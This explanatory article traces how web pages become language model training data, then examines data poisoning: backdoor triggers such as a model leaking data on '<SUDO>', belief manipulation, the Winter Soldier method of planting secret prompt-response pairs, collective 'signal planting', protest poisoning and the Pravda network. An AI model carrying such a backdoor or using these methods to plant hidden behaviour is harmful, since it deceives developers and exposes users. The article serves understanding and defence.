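# Deliberate influence on language model training data: data poisoning and openly made content

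## How web text becomes training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, and some people with no connection to an AI company do so in the hope that a later model will learn from what they write. Some do this to sabotage the model or spread propaganda through it, which researchers call data poisoning. Others openly publish facts, arguments or examples of good conduct because they expect future models to train on them.

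The people involved vary widely. States and their allies run propaganda outlets, the best known being the Pravda network, a large set of pro-Russian news sites. Marketers want chatbots to recommend their brands. Criminals could profit from a model with a hidden weakness, and some opponents of AI companies publish junk to spoil the data those companies collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides hostile aims into reaching a model's users through the model and degrading the model itself. AI safety researchers, essayists and campaigners for causes such as animal welfare try to influence models openly.

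All of them face the difficulty that developers discard most web text. Suppose an accordion repairer publishes a page of about 700 words on her own website today. The page recommends wax over synthetic glue for fixing reeds, and she would like chatbots to give the same advice.

### Crawling and text extraction

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, so the repairer makes the first decision about whether her page is collected. The large crawlers generally comply. Anthropic treats a block on its training crawler as covering a site's future material, and says that from 30 October 2026 it also recognises a general "no AI training" signal. If she had left her advice as a comment under somebody else's article, that site's owner would have made these choices.

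Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages maintained by a nonprofit of the same name. The nonprofit publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of the archive. Its crawler cannot fetch everything, so it ranks addresses, partly by harmonic centrality. For a site x, this measure adds up 1/d(y, x) over every other site y, where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site one click away from many others scores high. A new site that no other site links to scores zero, and the crawler may reach it late or never. When the crawler does visit a site, it usually captures only a randomly selected subset of the pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

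The big companies also use their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl and pages that the company's crawler, GPTBot, gathered from about 2018 to December 2025. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, which collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. Both companies mention filtering, but neither document gives the rules for keeping or discarding a page. Open projects publish theirs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Olmo 3*, and they released the data, code and intermediate versions behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

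The crawler collects HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page. Common Crawl stores it as the server sends it and runs none of the page's scripts, as Graf and colleagues point out, so anything a script would load is missing. An extraction tool then strips out the code, menus and footers and keeps what it identifies as the main text. The developer chooses the tool. Ettinger and colleagues use Resiliparse, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another model built on Common Crawl, describes using Trafilatura. Extraction removes pictures and layout, and may also remove a paragraph that looks too much like a menu. It can also lose the separation between an article and its comments. If a stranger has commented under the repairer's article, the comment can come out as more of the same plain text, and the later filters evaluate the document as a whole.

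### Filtering and deduplication

From this point on, the developer makes all the decisions, mostly through automatic rules rather than human review of individual pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl releases, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, and counted the documents that remained after each step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Initial collection | 252.6 billion |
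| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the final mix. The odds for any distinct page are better, because many pages were collected in several crawls and counted once for each.

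The first filter uses crude rules to drop pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that are very short or very long, have too many symbols, repeat themselves or contain stock spam phrases. A small classifier predicts each document's language. Ettinger and colleagues keep only English, so they would drop a Portuguese version of the accordion page here, however good it was. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* keeps English and Chinese, and OpenAI describes the data for GPT-5.5 as multilingual.

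Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts produce identical hashes (short codes computed from the text). For near copies, Ettinger and colleagues use MinHash, which gives each document a compact fingerprint for estimating how much two documents overlap without comparing every pair in full. Overlap here means Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. The pipeline keeps the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near copies. If a content farm has copied the repairer's article, the pipeline may keep the farm's version and discard the original, and her name and address may be lost with it. A last pass finds passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus and removes the repeats, leaving at least one copy.

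Deduplication makes the simplest tactic for influencing a model, posting the same text on hundreds of sites, less effective. It does much less against hundreds of differently worded pages that make the same claim, because it compares wording.

The next step scores documents for quality in a narrow sense. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from a set of instruction-and-answer data, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum. A document's score measures how much it resembles that set. A clear how-to page that recommends wax over glue for accordion reeds should score well, but a page in the same style that recommends glue should score about as well, because the classifier doesn't check which advice is correct.

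The pipeline also sorts documents into 24 topics. To decide how much of each topic to include, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixes and compared how well each model predicted the text of a set of test tasks. The best-performing mix was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the pipeline includes the best-scoring text more than once, up to seven times. In the developers' example, it leaves out the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times.

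Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. The rewrite replaces the author's wording but may keep her advice.

### Pretraining and the base model

A model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Tokens in the Olmo 3 web data average about four and a half characters (calculated from the published totals), so the accordion page is roughly 900 tokens long. The full pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens. If the page is included once, it makes up about one part in 6.6 billion of the mix.

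Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it took more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that follows was assigned probability p, the penalty is −log p, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question about accordion reeds, a base model may answer it, or may just as well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web too.

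The same arithmetic helps to explain why some text affects a model more than other text. In each update, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the model already expects the token, p is close to 1 and almost nothing changes. A page that appears once gives one small push, mixed with the pushes from all the other text in the same batch, and trillions of later tokens can undo it. When a page is repeated, its pushes can add up. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a training set of openly licensed text, mentions increased memorization as one reason for removing duplicates.

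Distinctive text has a different advantage. The model predicts it badly at first, so 1 − p is large, and few other pages use the same words in some other way and pull the weights back. A made-up product name has almost no competition, while a claim about the French Revolution competes with a great many other pages. The repairer's subject is somewhere in between, probably nearer the product name, and that helps her more than good prose would. She can't do much about repetition because deduplication removes her copies, but the developer can repeat her page by placing it in the top 5%.

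### Midtraining and post-training

Midtraining is a shorter stage on a smaller, selected body of text. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked examples of reasoning. Much of this text was synthetic, meaning that models had generated it. About 22 billion of the tokens came from ordinary web pages in a high-quality subset of Common Crawl, but the developers took only 18.3 million documents from a pool of 965 million, so the repairer's page would be very unlikely to get in. If it did, its share of the midtraining data would be about sixty times its share of the pretraining data. A further stage uses long documents to teach the model to handle long inputs, and a 700-word page is of little use for that.

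Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Anthropic describes the goal for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave. The company and its contractors choose nearly all of this training material, so an outsider's web page seldom enters it directly. User data is an exception. OpenAI may train on conversations with its products, depending on users' settings, and a user can paste anything into a conversation.

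At this stage, an outsider can lose influence they had already gained. Even if the base model has absorbed the advice about wax, post-training may still teach the assistant to hedge, decline or prefer another style of answer, and the advice then won't show in what the model tells people.

### Training and retrieval

A web page published today can be expected to take months to reach a released model, or a few weeks at best. The newest web pages in Olmo 3's training data date from the end of 2024, the main training took about 56 days, and the developers published their report in December 2025. Commercial schedules are shorter. GPTBot finished collecting data for GPT-5.5 in December 2025, and the model went on sale in the European Union on 23 April 2026. ClaudeBot collected data for Claude Opus 5 into July 2026, the month Anthropic released the model, but Anthropic does not disclose how much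 of the late material it used or in which stage of training.

A web page can also change a chatbot's answer through retrieval, in which the system looks up pages when someone asks a question and adds their text to the model's input. Retrieval does not change the model's weights. OpenAI uses separate bots for training and retrieval: GPTBot gathers pages for training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User can visit a page in response to a user's question. Anthropic makes the same division with ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site owner can allow search and refuse training, or the reverse, though OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to visits that a user triggers.

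The repairer's page could therefore appear in an answer on the day she publishes it, if a search finds it or a user supplies the address. The effect lasts only for that conversation, depends on the page ranking well for that question, and ends when she takes the page down. Deleting the page does not change a model that has already trained on it.

When a chatbot repeats a propaganda site's claim and links to the site, it probably found the claim through web search, and the claim may not be in its training data at all. Asking again with search turned off helps show whether the claim came from search or from training, but many published tests were run with search on or do not report the setting.

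### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to make a model behave in ways that its developer and users would reject. For example, someone might fill comment sections with claims that raw pork is safe to eat so that a later model will repeat them to cooks.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. Anthropic gives the example of a model that leaks sensitive data when an attacker includes the trigger `<SUDO>` but otherwise works normally. An attacker wants a trigger that ordinary users will never type, partly so that nobody discovers the behaviour during testing.

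Belief manipulation shifts what a model says about a subject for everyone who asks, without needing a trigger. Graf and colleagues use short texts asserting that Citroën makes better cars than Renault, citing qualities such as comfort and handling of rough roads, to try to make a model trained on them favour Citroën. Each text looks like an ordinary opinion that anyone is free to hold.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that an attacker has planted, measured in tokens or in documents. A thousand planted pages of 900 tokens each, in a mix the size of Olmo 3's, make a rate of about 0.000015% by tokens and 0.000026% by documents, so it matters which measure a researcher means. The rate also falls as training sets grow, even if the amount of planted text stays the same. Anthropic therefore prefers to count documents, and puts the number that can plant a simple backdoor at 250.

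## What separates poisoning from teaching

A paragraph praising Citroën can be someone's honest opinion or one of thousands that an attacker planted, and the wording may be the same. Data poisoning is defined by what a model's developer and users would reject, but this definition doesn't provide a way to tell the two apart. People who try to distinguish them use different criteria: the author's intent, whether the content is true, whether the author disclosed the purpose, the presence of a hidden trigger, a volume far beyond what human readers could want, harm to users, and whether the text would still influence the model if the curator, the person who assembles the training set, knew everything about it.

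Four invented texts help to test these criteria.

- The gibberish page opens with ordinary prose, followed by a string that nobody would normally type and several hundred random words. A model that trains on enough pages like it may produce nonsense whenever the string appears in a prompt.
- The propaganda article is one of thousands about a war that a network of sites publishes under made-up names, partly so that language models will absorb or cite them. Researchers call this LLM grooming.
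- The novel is about an AI that helps a town through a flood and owns up to its mistakes. Its title page says that a language model wrote it and that the publisher hopes later models will train on it.
- The essay argues that eating animals is wrong. Its author signs it and would like both people and models to agree with her.

| Criterion | Gibberish page | Propaganda article | Novel | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
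| Author means harm | Probably | Perhaps not | No | No |
| Content is false | Neither true nor false | Often in part | Fiction | Disputed |
| Purpose is disclosed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden trigger | Yes | No | No | No |
| Volume beyond human interest | No | Yes | Not for one book | No |
| Harm to users | If someone uses the string | Yes | Unlikely | Depends on the ethics |
| Works even if the curator knows everything | No | No | Yes | Yes |

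### Testing the criteria

Most definitions start with intent. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning as the injection of maliciously designed data to achieve an attacker's malicious goals. That fits the gibberish page, although a security researcher could publish the same page to test a filter. The propaganda article is harder to classify, because its writer may sincerely believe that the world is getting the war wrong, yet the article is still just as misleading. The wish to influence a model can't be what distinguishes poisoning either, since the novel's publisher and the essayist have it too.

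Whether a text is true is a poor test for separating poisoning from teaching in these four cases. Random words are neither true nor false, a novel makes few factual claims, and people have argued about eating animals for centuries without agreeing. Only the propaganda article contains much that a reader could check, and a skilled propagandist can mislead with true facts by leaving out the inconvenient ones. Someone can also publish a false statement without poisoning anything, as when an accordion repairer sincerely recommends the wrong glue.

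Disclosure works better, but it is not enough by itself. A page whose author announces that she wants chatbots to recommend raw pork is open but still dangerous, though the announcement gives the curator a chance to drop the page. The essay needs no notice because anyone who reads it can see that it is trying to persuade, but the novel needs one because a reader would otherwise take it for ordinary fiction and have no reason to think about training sets.

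A hidden trigger is the clearest of the seven warning signs, because human readers have no use for a page that links nonsense to a string they will never type. But the propaganda article has no trigger, nor does any other belief manipulation, so a curator who looked only for triggers would let all of it through.

Volume matters because a model learns partly from how often people write things. If ten people hold an opinion and publish ten thousand articles about it, the model gets a false picture of how widespread it is, even if every article is honest. It is hard to decide how much is too much. Having few readers doesn't show that a page is poison, since most honest web pages, including the accordion repairer's, have few, and machines produce millions of useful weather reports and product listings that hardly anyone opens. A limit on volume would also miss the gibberish page, because a few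 hundred copies of a backdoor are a tiny amount of text.

Most people ultimately care about harm to users, but that depends on the model as well as the text. The string in the gibberish page may never turn up in a real conversation. But if it triggered a leak of private data instead of nonsense, an attacker could do serious damage by using it once. The essay might harm nobody, or it might lead a model to lecture people who asked for a recipe.

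The last criterion comes closest to the definition. Suppose the curator knew who wrote a text, why, how many similar texts existed and what they would do to the model. The curator would discard the gibberish page. They might keep a few propaganda articles, labelled so that the model could learn to recognise propaganda, but that would defeat the publisher's purpose. They might keep or discard the novel and the essay, but the writers of both have no reason to fear what the curator knows.

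A better test for poisoning is whether the author's plan depends on the curator not knowing about it, rather than whether the curator would accept the material. Curators have interests of their own. One who works for the government behind the propaganda might welcome it, and one at an AI company might throw out an essay that criticises the company. The critic is still not a poisoner, because she publishes openly and her plan doesn't depend on the curator's ignorance. If the company leaves her essay out, she has lost an argument with the curator without deceiving anyone.

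Some writers are uneasy even about open persuasion. *Writing For The AIs*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about arguing for one's beliefs to future models, separates basic ideas about freedom, fairness and education, which let people with different values live together, from the particular values each person builds on top of them. Its author suspects that a decent AI would need to have the basic ideas already, and that the particular values by definition should not be imposed on other people. The essay about eating animals raises this worry even though it passes the tests of disclosure, triggers and volume. If a model adopted its conclusion and silently applied it to everyone who asked about dinner, many users would object, however honest the essayist had been.

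### Data owners who plant secrets

Some people have a good reason to do what a poisoner does. Suppose Alice publishes a collection of texts and suspects that Bob has trained a model on it without permission. Asking the model to recite her texts may prove nothing, because developers try to stop models from repeating training data word for word. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't depend on recitation.

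Alice picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. Using her own model, she calculates the direction in which training on the secret prompt and response would push the model's weights. She then searches for other texts that together push the weights in the same direction, measuring the match by the cosine of the angle between the two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles). Tokens are whole units, so she can't alter a text by tiny amounts. She therefore gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusts those probabilities smoothly, and draws tokens from them at the end. She scatters the resulting texts through her collection before publishing it. If Bob trains a model on the collection, it learns to give the secret response to the secret prompt, even though neither appears in the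 collection.

To check, Alice types the secret prompt into Bob's model and looks at the 20 most likely tokens at each position of the response. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never trained on her collection would have about a 1 in 2,457 chance of including any one secret token in its top 20. The chance of it including all five tokens of a five-token response would be about 1 in 90 quadrillion. Alice can therefore calculate the exact risk of accusing Bob falsely, which was not possible with earlier tests of whether a model had trained on a given text.

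Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch, on 5 or 10 billion tokens each, of which 0.003% were planted. The secret tokens appeared in the top 20 predictions 20% of the time in the smallest model, 80% in the middle one and 100% in the largest. For the largest model, the probability of getting its best result by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. For a simpler method, which mixes pairs of tokens from the secret into random text, that probability was about 1 in 650. Scores on standard tests barely changed, so whoever trained the model would have had no reason to suspect anything. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not weaken the effect.

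The amount of planted text mattered more than its share of the training data. The researchers kept the number of planted tokens the same while increasing the training data from 5 to 10 to 20 billion tokens. The success rate was 25% at the first two sizes and 20% at the largest. They put the critical mass at about 120,000 planted tokens. Anthropic likewise prefers to count poisoned documents rather than measure their share.

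Bob could defend himself quite easily, though. The planted texts read as gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked them all as low quality. The researchers also inserted each text several times, so deduplication would probably remove the repeats. The sample they print contains fragments of the secret, including its closing words, so only the full sequence is absent from the training data. They did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

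By most of the criteria, Alice looks like a poisoner. Her texts are meaningless, they contain what is in effect a hidden trigger, and her plan fails if Bob finds them. But no ordinary user will type 256 random tokens, so the trigger harms nobody, and Bob may have had no right to the data. The criterion about the curator's knowledge depends on the curator being entitled to a training set free of surprises. When that entitlement is in doubt, secrecy can be fair, just as a shopkeeper may mark banknotes without warning the thief. The same method would be an ordinary attack if someone used it to do harm, and Bouaziz and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use it to plant biases or vulnerabilities.

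### Doubts about the threat, and constructive uses

He et al. think that researchers have spent too much effort on attacks that would be hard to carry out. Many studies assume that the attacker can insert or change training data, but developers seldom publish their training sets. They also clean web text thoroughly before using it and supervise the production of post-training data themselves. Training also happens in several stages. An attacker who succeeds at one stage has no control over the next, and later training can dilute or overwrite the planted behaviour. A user's examples in the prompt may weaken it further.

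The point about access is strong for a company's private collection of example conversations and weaker for pretraining. Outsiders can't edit a finished training set, but they can publish on sites that crawlers visit. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who uses browser-automation software to leave comments on large numbers of other people's sites for crawlers to collect and models to train on. He and colleagues themselves recommend research on this sort of weakness, and cite earlier work on timing malicious Wikipedia edits to land just before someone takes a snapshot of the site. Researchers would have to measure how much planted text gets through.

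Their doubt about later stages is better supported. They cite experiments in which preference training reduced the effect of poisoned instructions, and they want researchers to test whether attackers who control only the pretraining data can influence the finished assistant. *Winter Soldier* tests this only partly, since training on a billion clean tokens of ordinary text is a much milder obstacle than full post-training.

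He and colleagues also propose good uses for the methods. A developer could plant a private trigger and response in its own model, then try the trigger on a rival's product to check whether the rival had copied the model. Developers could also teach a model to refuse harmful requests by making the requests themselves the triggers. To study bias, a researcher could look for small changes to the training data that strengthen the link between "engineer" and male names, identify the patterns responsible, and then make the opposite changes. Researchers could also plant triggers of different lengths to learn what models memorise most easily, or put wrong steps into worked examples to see which steps matter for reasoning. These proposals come from a position paper that reports no experiments of its own.

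In nearly all of these cases, the "attacker" is the developer or a researcher with full access to the data. Nothing is hidden from the curator, so by the usual definition these cases are not poisoning. A criminal would use the same technique, which suggests that technique can't be what makes something poisoning. The exception is the trigger for catching a rival, which depends on somebody else's ignorance and raises the same questions as Alice's secret.

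### Protest and collective action

Protesters are a harder case because some of them want the model to get worse. The Poison Fountain campaign, for example, offers website owners corrupted text to feed to AI crawlers. A supporter may believe that AI companies have taken people's work without asking, or that more capable models would be dangerous, and that spoiling the data is a fair response. The campaign is public, but the spoiled pages only work if curators fail to recognise them. Any damage to the model also affects users who have no part in the dispute.

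Protesters have gentler options than poisoning. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) uses the term "data leverage" for the power people have over a system because it learns from their data. The term covers both data strikes, in which people withhold data, and coordinated changes to data. A writer who blocks training crawlers from her site is on a data strike. Her strike does not depend on deceiving anyone, because the company has to manage without her work even if it knows what she is doing.

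The best-developed theory of coordinated changes comes from Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. They consider a company that trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on data from its platform's users. Their main example is a site for freelancers, where the classifier reads résumés and predicts skills. A fraction of the freelancers agree to add the same inconspicuous mark to their résumés, such as an unusual dash every 20 words, and to pair the marked résumés with a particular label. They hope the classifier will then give that label to any résumé with the mark. The researchers call this planting a signal.

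In the corrected version of the paper, from 2024, the collective's success is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

where the symbols mean the following.

- α (alpha) is the fraction of the training data that the collective controls.
- S(α) is the probability that the classifier assigns the target label to an ordinary example after someone adds the signal to it.
- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on how often examples in the ordinary data already look like examples with the signal. A rare signal has a small ξ.
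- Δ (delta) measures the competition. For each example that carries the signal, take the probability of the most likely label in the ordinary data and subtract the probability of the target label. Δ is the largest such gap, and is never more than 1.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the classifier falls short of an ideal one, which would always choose the most probable label. It is 0 for the ideal classifier, and the formula needs it to be below 0.5.

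An ideal classifier gives each résumé the label it most often has in the training data. For a résumé with the signal, the collective supplies copies with the target label, while among everyone else's copies another label leads the target label by at most Δ. The classifier therefore chooses the target label if the résumé's frequency among members, times α, exceeds its frequency among ordinary users, times (1 − α)Δ. So the collective can fail on a résumé only if the résumé's frequency among members is at most (1 − α)Δ/α times its frequency among ordinary users. The frequencies of all such résumés among ordinary users total at most ξ, so their frequencies among members total at most (1 − α)Δξ/α, which is the amount that the formula subtracts from 1.

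If 100 of 25,000 freelancers take part, α is 0.004 and (1 − α)/α is 249. With the worst competition (Δ = 1), an ideal classifier (ε = 0) and a mark that occurs in one ordinary résumé in 10,000 (ξ = 0.0001), S is at least 1 − 249 × 0.0001, or about 97.5%. With a slightly worse classifier (ε = 0.05), it is still at least 97.2%. But if the mark occurs in one ordinary résumé in 100, even with an ideal classifier, the formula gives 1 − 2.49, which is below zero and so guarantees nothing. The collective would then need about 9% of the data, or 2,270 people, to guarantee 90% success, compared with 25 people for the rarer mark.

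The experiments by Hardt and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to classify 25,000 real résumés. When the collective could change both text and labels, it controlled the predictions with fewer than 125 résumés. Real freelancers may not be able to choose their labels, so the researchers also tried changing only the text, and only in résumés that already had the target label. Changing about 10% of those résumés reliably got the label included among the predicted skills, but not ranked first.

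Members of a collective have to follow the shared plan fairly exactly. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some cases success dropped from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A collective with 0.25% of the data, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than one twice its size in which 40% made mistakes.

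Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", arguing that users are legitimately pursuing their own interests, which differ from the company's, but they acknowledge that it is technically close to poisoning. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) refers to the altered examples as "poisoned data". Whether the tactic is fair seems to depend on who it harms. In a music experiment in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a collective added one song to randomly chosen playlists, which made the system recommend the song more often and left other users' recommendations mostly unchanged. A hidden dash that makes an unqualified freelancer look like a database administrator is less fair, because an employer may rely on it when hiring.

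### From classifiers to language models

The importance of rarity is the part of the theory that most plausibly applies to language models, since distinctive text has an advantage there too. The theory's formula does not carry over.

The theory of algorithmic collective action assumes a fixed list of labels, but a language model produces open-ended text. In a backdoor attack, the trigger loosely corresponds to the signal and the planted behaviour to the label. Belief manipulation doesn't fit the theory in this way, because the planted text has to affect the answer to every question about Citroën, however the user phrases it, and ordinary pages about Citroën are common. Later extensions to several groups, including *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), still rely on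 labels.

The formula also implies that if nobody else uses a collective's string, so that ξ is zero, a collective of any size is certain to succeed, even with a single document. Few people would expect a language model to learn a backdoor from one page in three billion. The prediction is wrong because it relies on the assumption that the model is close to ideal on the signal itself. Hardt and colleagues trained their classifier for five passes over the same résumés, and found that the collective was less successful with fewer passes. A language model may be trained on a given web page only once.

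The theory also assumes that the company trains on whatever its users supply. A language model developer discards most of what it collects, so α has to mean the collective's share of the data after filtering, which the collective can't know in advance. Post-training then changes the model further. One person can also use a language model to publish as much text on the web as thousands of people, whereas each person on a freelancing site has one résumé.

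### Well-meant floods

That last difference matters for people with good intentions too. Hyperstition AI is a project to publish thousands of AI-written novels in which AI turns out well. One labelled novel of this kind passes every criterion, but five thousand are more than readers want and would give one publisher's view of AI the weight of a whole genre. Astral Codex Ten predicts that if models average over all their training data, a few savvy people will publish at this scale and everyone else will become irrelevant. That would include the essayist who spent a month on her argument about animals, and a rival who disagreed with the novels and wrote only one.

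Labels make a flood of this kind much less troubling than propaganda on the same scale. A curator who can see that the novels belong together can choose how many to include, and the publisher has deceived nobody. This works only if the label stays with the text. If the publisher puts each chapter on a separate web page and the label only on the title page, a crawler may collect a chapter without it. Somebody may also copy the book to another site and leave the label out. A publisher who is serious about disclosure would have to repeat the label in the main text of every page.

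### What a curator can see

A curator has billions of documents and doesn't know who wrote most of them or why. Some of the criteria can still be partly checked from the text. The gibberish page looks odd enough for a filter to catch, though an attacker could hide a trigger in fluent prose. A label stating a page's purpose is easy to read, but its absence means little, since honest people don't usually explain their motives either. Factual claims can be checked one at a time, but doing this for the whole web would be too expensive.

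A curator has to compare many documents to judge volume, and rewording can hide the fact that they belong together. Harm appears only when someone trains a model and examines how it behaves, by which time the text has already affected the model. Intent is not visible in the data at all. A real curator can only guess what a fully informed one would do, because nobody has that information.

Suppose the accordion repairer recommends wax because forty years of work have convinced her, and a wax company posts the same 700 words under an invented name on a site it set up last week. Because the text is identical, the curator would need to know who published each page, how old each site is and what else appeared at the same time to treat the two pages differently.

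## Records of covert and hostile campaigns

Investigators who study real campaigns start out knowing who built the sites, what else those people publish and when the pages appeared, information that a curator lacks. From this they can usually work out how a campaign operates and roughly how much it publishes. The motive is harder to establish, because the same web page can persuade readers, rank well in search results, appear in chatbots' answers and end up in training data.

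### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government service that investigates foreign information operations, first exposed the Pravda network. For its report *Portal Kombat* (2024), it followed a group of at least 193 sites from September to December 2023 and found that none published anything original. The sites began with local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine, they turned to the occupied Ukrainian territories, and later to Western countries. VIGINUM calls the whole group Portal Kombat. "Pravda network", from the Russian word for truth, usually refers to the part aimed at foreign audiences.

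Software does nearly all the publishing. It copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and Russian news organisations, translates them and puts them on sites for different countries and languages. CEDMO, a Central European research group, examined 4.3 million of the articles and traced as many as 75% to Telegram. The most copied news organisation is the state agency TASS, with 136,000 articles, according to *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Nobody seems to check the translations. The site for Taiwan spelled the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", a mistake a program makes when it copies the Russian spelling letter by letter.

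The sites lead back to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, has built and maintained news sites since at least 2013, according to VIGINUM (2024). DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that TigerWeb's logo appeared on archived copies of two of the earliest sites. VIGINUM suspected that the company was working for a client, whom it could not identify. The European Union put Shevchenko and TigerWeb on its sanctions list in July 2025. The reasons for listing Shevchenko in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) state that TigerWeb runs Portal Kombat and that he supports policies attributable to the Russian government, but they do not mention AI. There is therefore good evidence of who operates the sites, but less of who ordered them.

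### How much the network publishes

The best-known figure, 3.6 million articles a year, is a projection from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The American Sunlight Project (ASP), a Washington group that studies disinformation, picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted the articles each one published over 48 hours in January or early February 2025. The average was 213.4 articles per site. At that rate, all 97 sites would publish roughly 10,000 articles a day, or more than 3.6 million a year.

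The sample was small and uneven. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 articles, more than the other nine together, while the site for Guinea-Bissau published three. Without the Serbian site, the same method gives about 2 million articles a year. But the sample did not include the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. ASP therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low.

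Other writers soon reported the projection as a count. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) write in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the monitoring company NewsGuard, that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that Western AI systems now incorporate them in their outputs. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, also treats 3.6 million as the output of a single year. ASP sampled the sites themselves in 2025, so its sample supports neither the 2024 date nor the claim about AI systems.

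A Guardian report excerpted in Briefly's *Hundreds of English-language websites link to pro-Kremlin propaganda* says the network published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024, which would be about 2.2 million for that year. The Guardian credits researchers who track the network. Pulse-Z attributes the 23,000 figure to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, but it does not appear in ISD's *Link by link* (2025), which counts more than 5.8 million articles from 87 sites since 2014. The estimates disagree about particular years, but they suggest that output grew quickly, from about 6,000 articles a day to 10,000 and then, at least briefly, to 23,000.

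These figures count pages, and many of the pages are duplicates. ASP found identical articles on the sites for North Korea and Syria, and expected a new English-language option to put the same article on dozens of sites. Deduplication would leave one copy of each duplicated text, and a developer who wants only English would then drop most of the translations. The number of different texts available for training an English-language model is therefore much smaller than the page counts.

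### The intended audience

Very few people read the sites directly. The one for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Of the 67 Telegram channels in the network that ASP examined, half had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, runs sites that are far easier to use, so pro-Russian publishers can build sites for human readers when they want to.

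ASP inferred that the network's main audience was probably automated, consisting of search engine crawlers and programs that collect text for language models. ASP coined the term "LLM grooming" in its report, but wrote only that the network "may" have been built to flood language models. Danet uses the term narrowly for contaminating training data and broadly to cover retrieval as well, so a writer can easily present evidence about one as evidence about the other. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating the data that chatbots *retrieve*, which would leave the models themselves unchanged.

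Besides the low readership, ASP points to the network's automation, search engine optimisation and timing. The report dates the network to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. The timing is weak evidence, because a footnote in the same report dates the network's start to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and TigerWeb's founder had been running news sites for years by then. He may have just added more countries to a system he already had.

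ASP also considers two other motives possible, and says all three could be true together. One is saturation, because more copies make people more likely to come across the message and, after seeing it several times, to believe it. The other is to make the message seem to come from many independent sources, such as news sites, social media accounts and encyclopedia pages.

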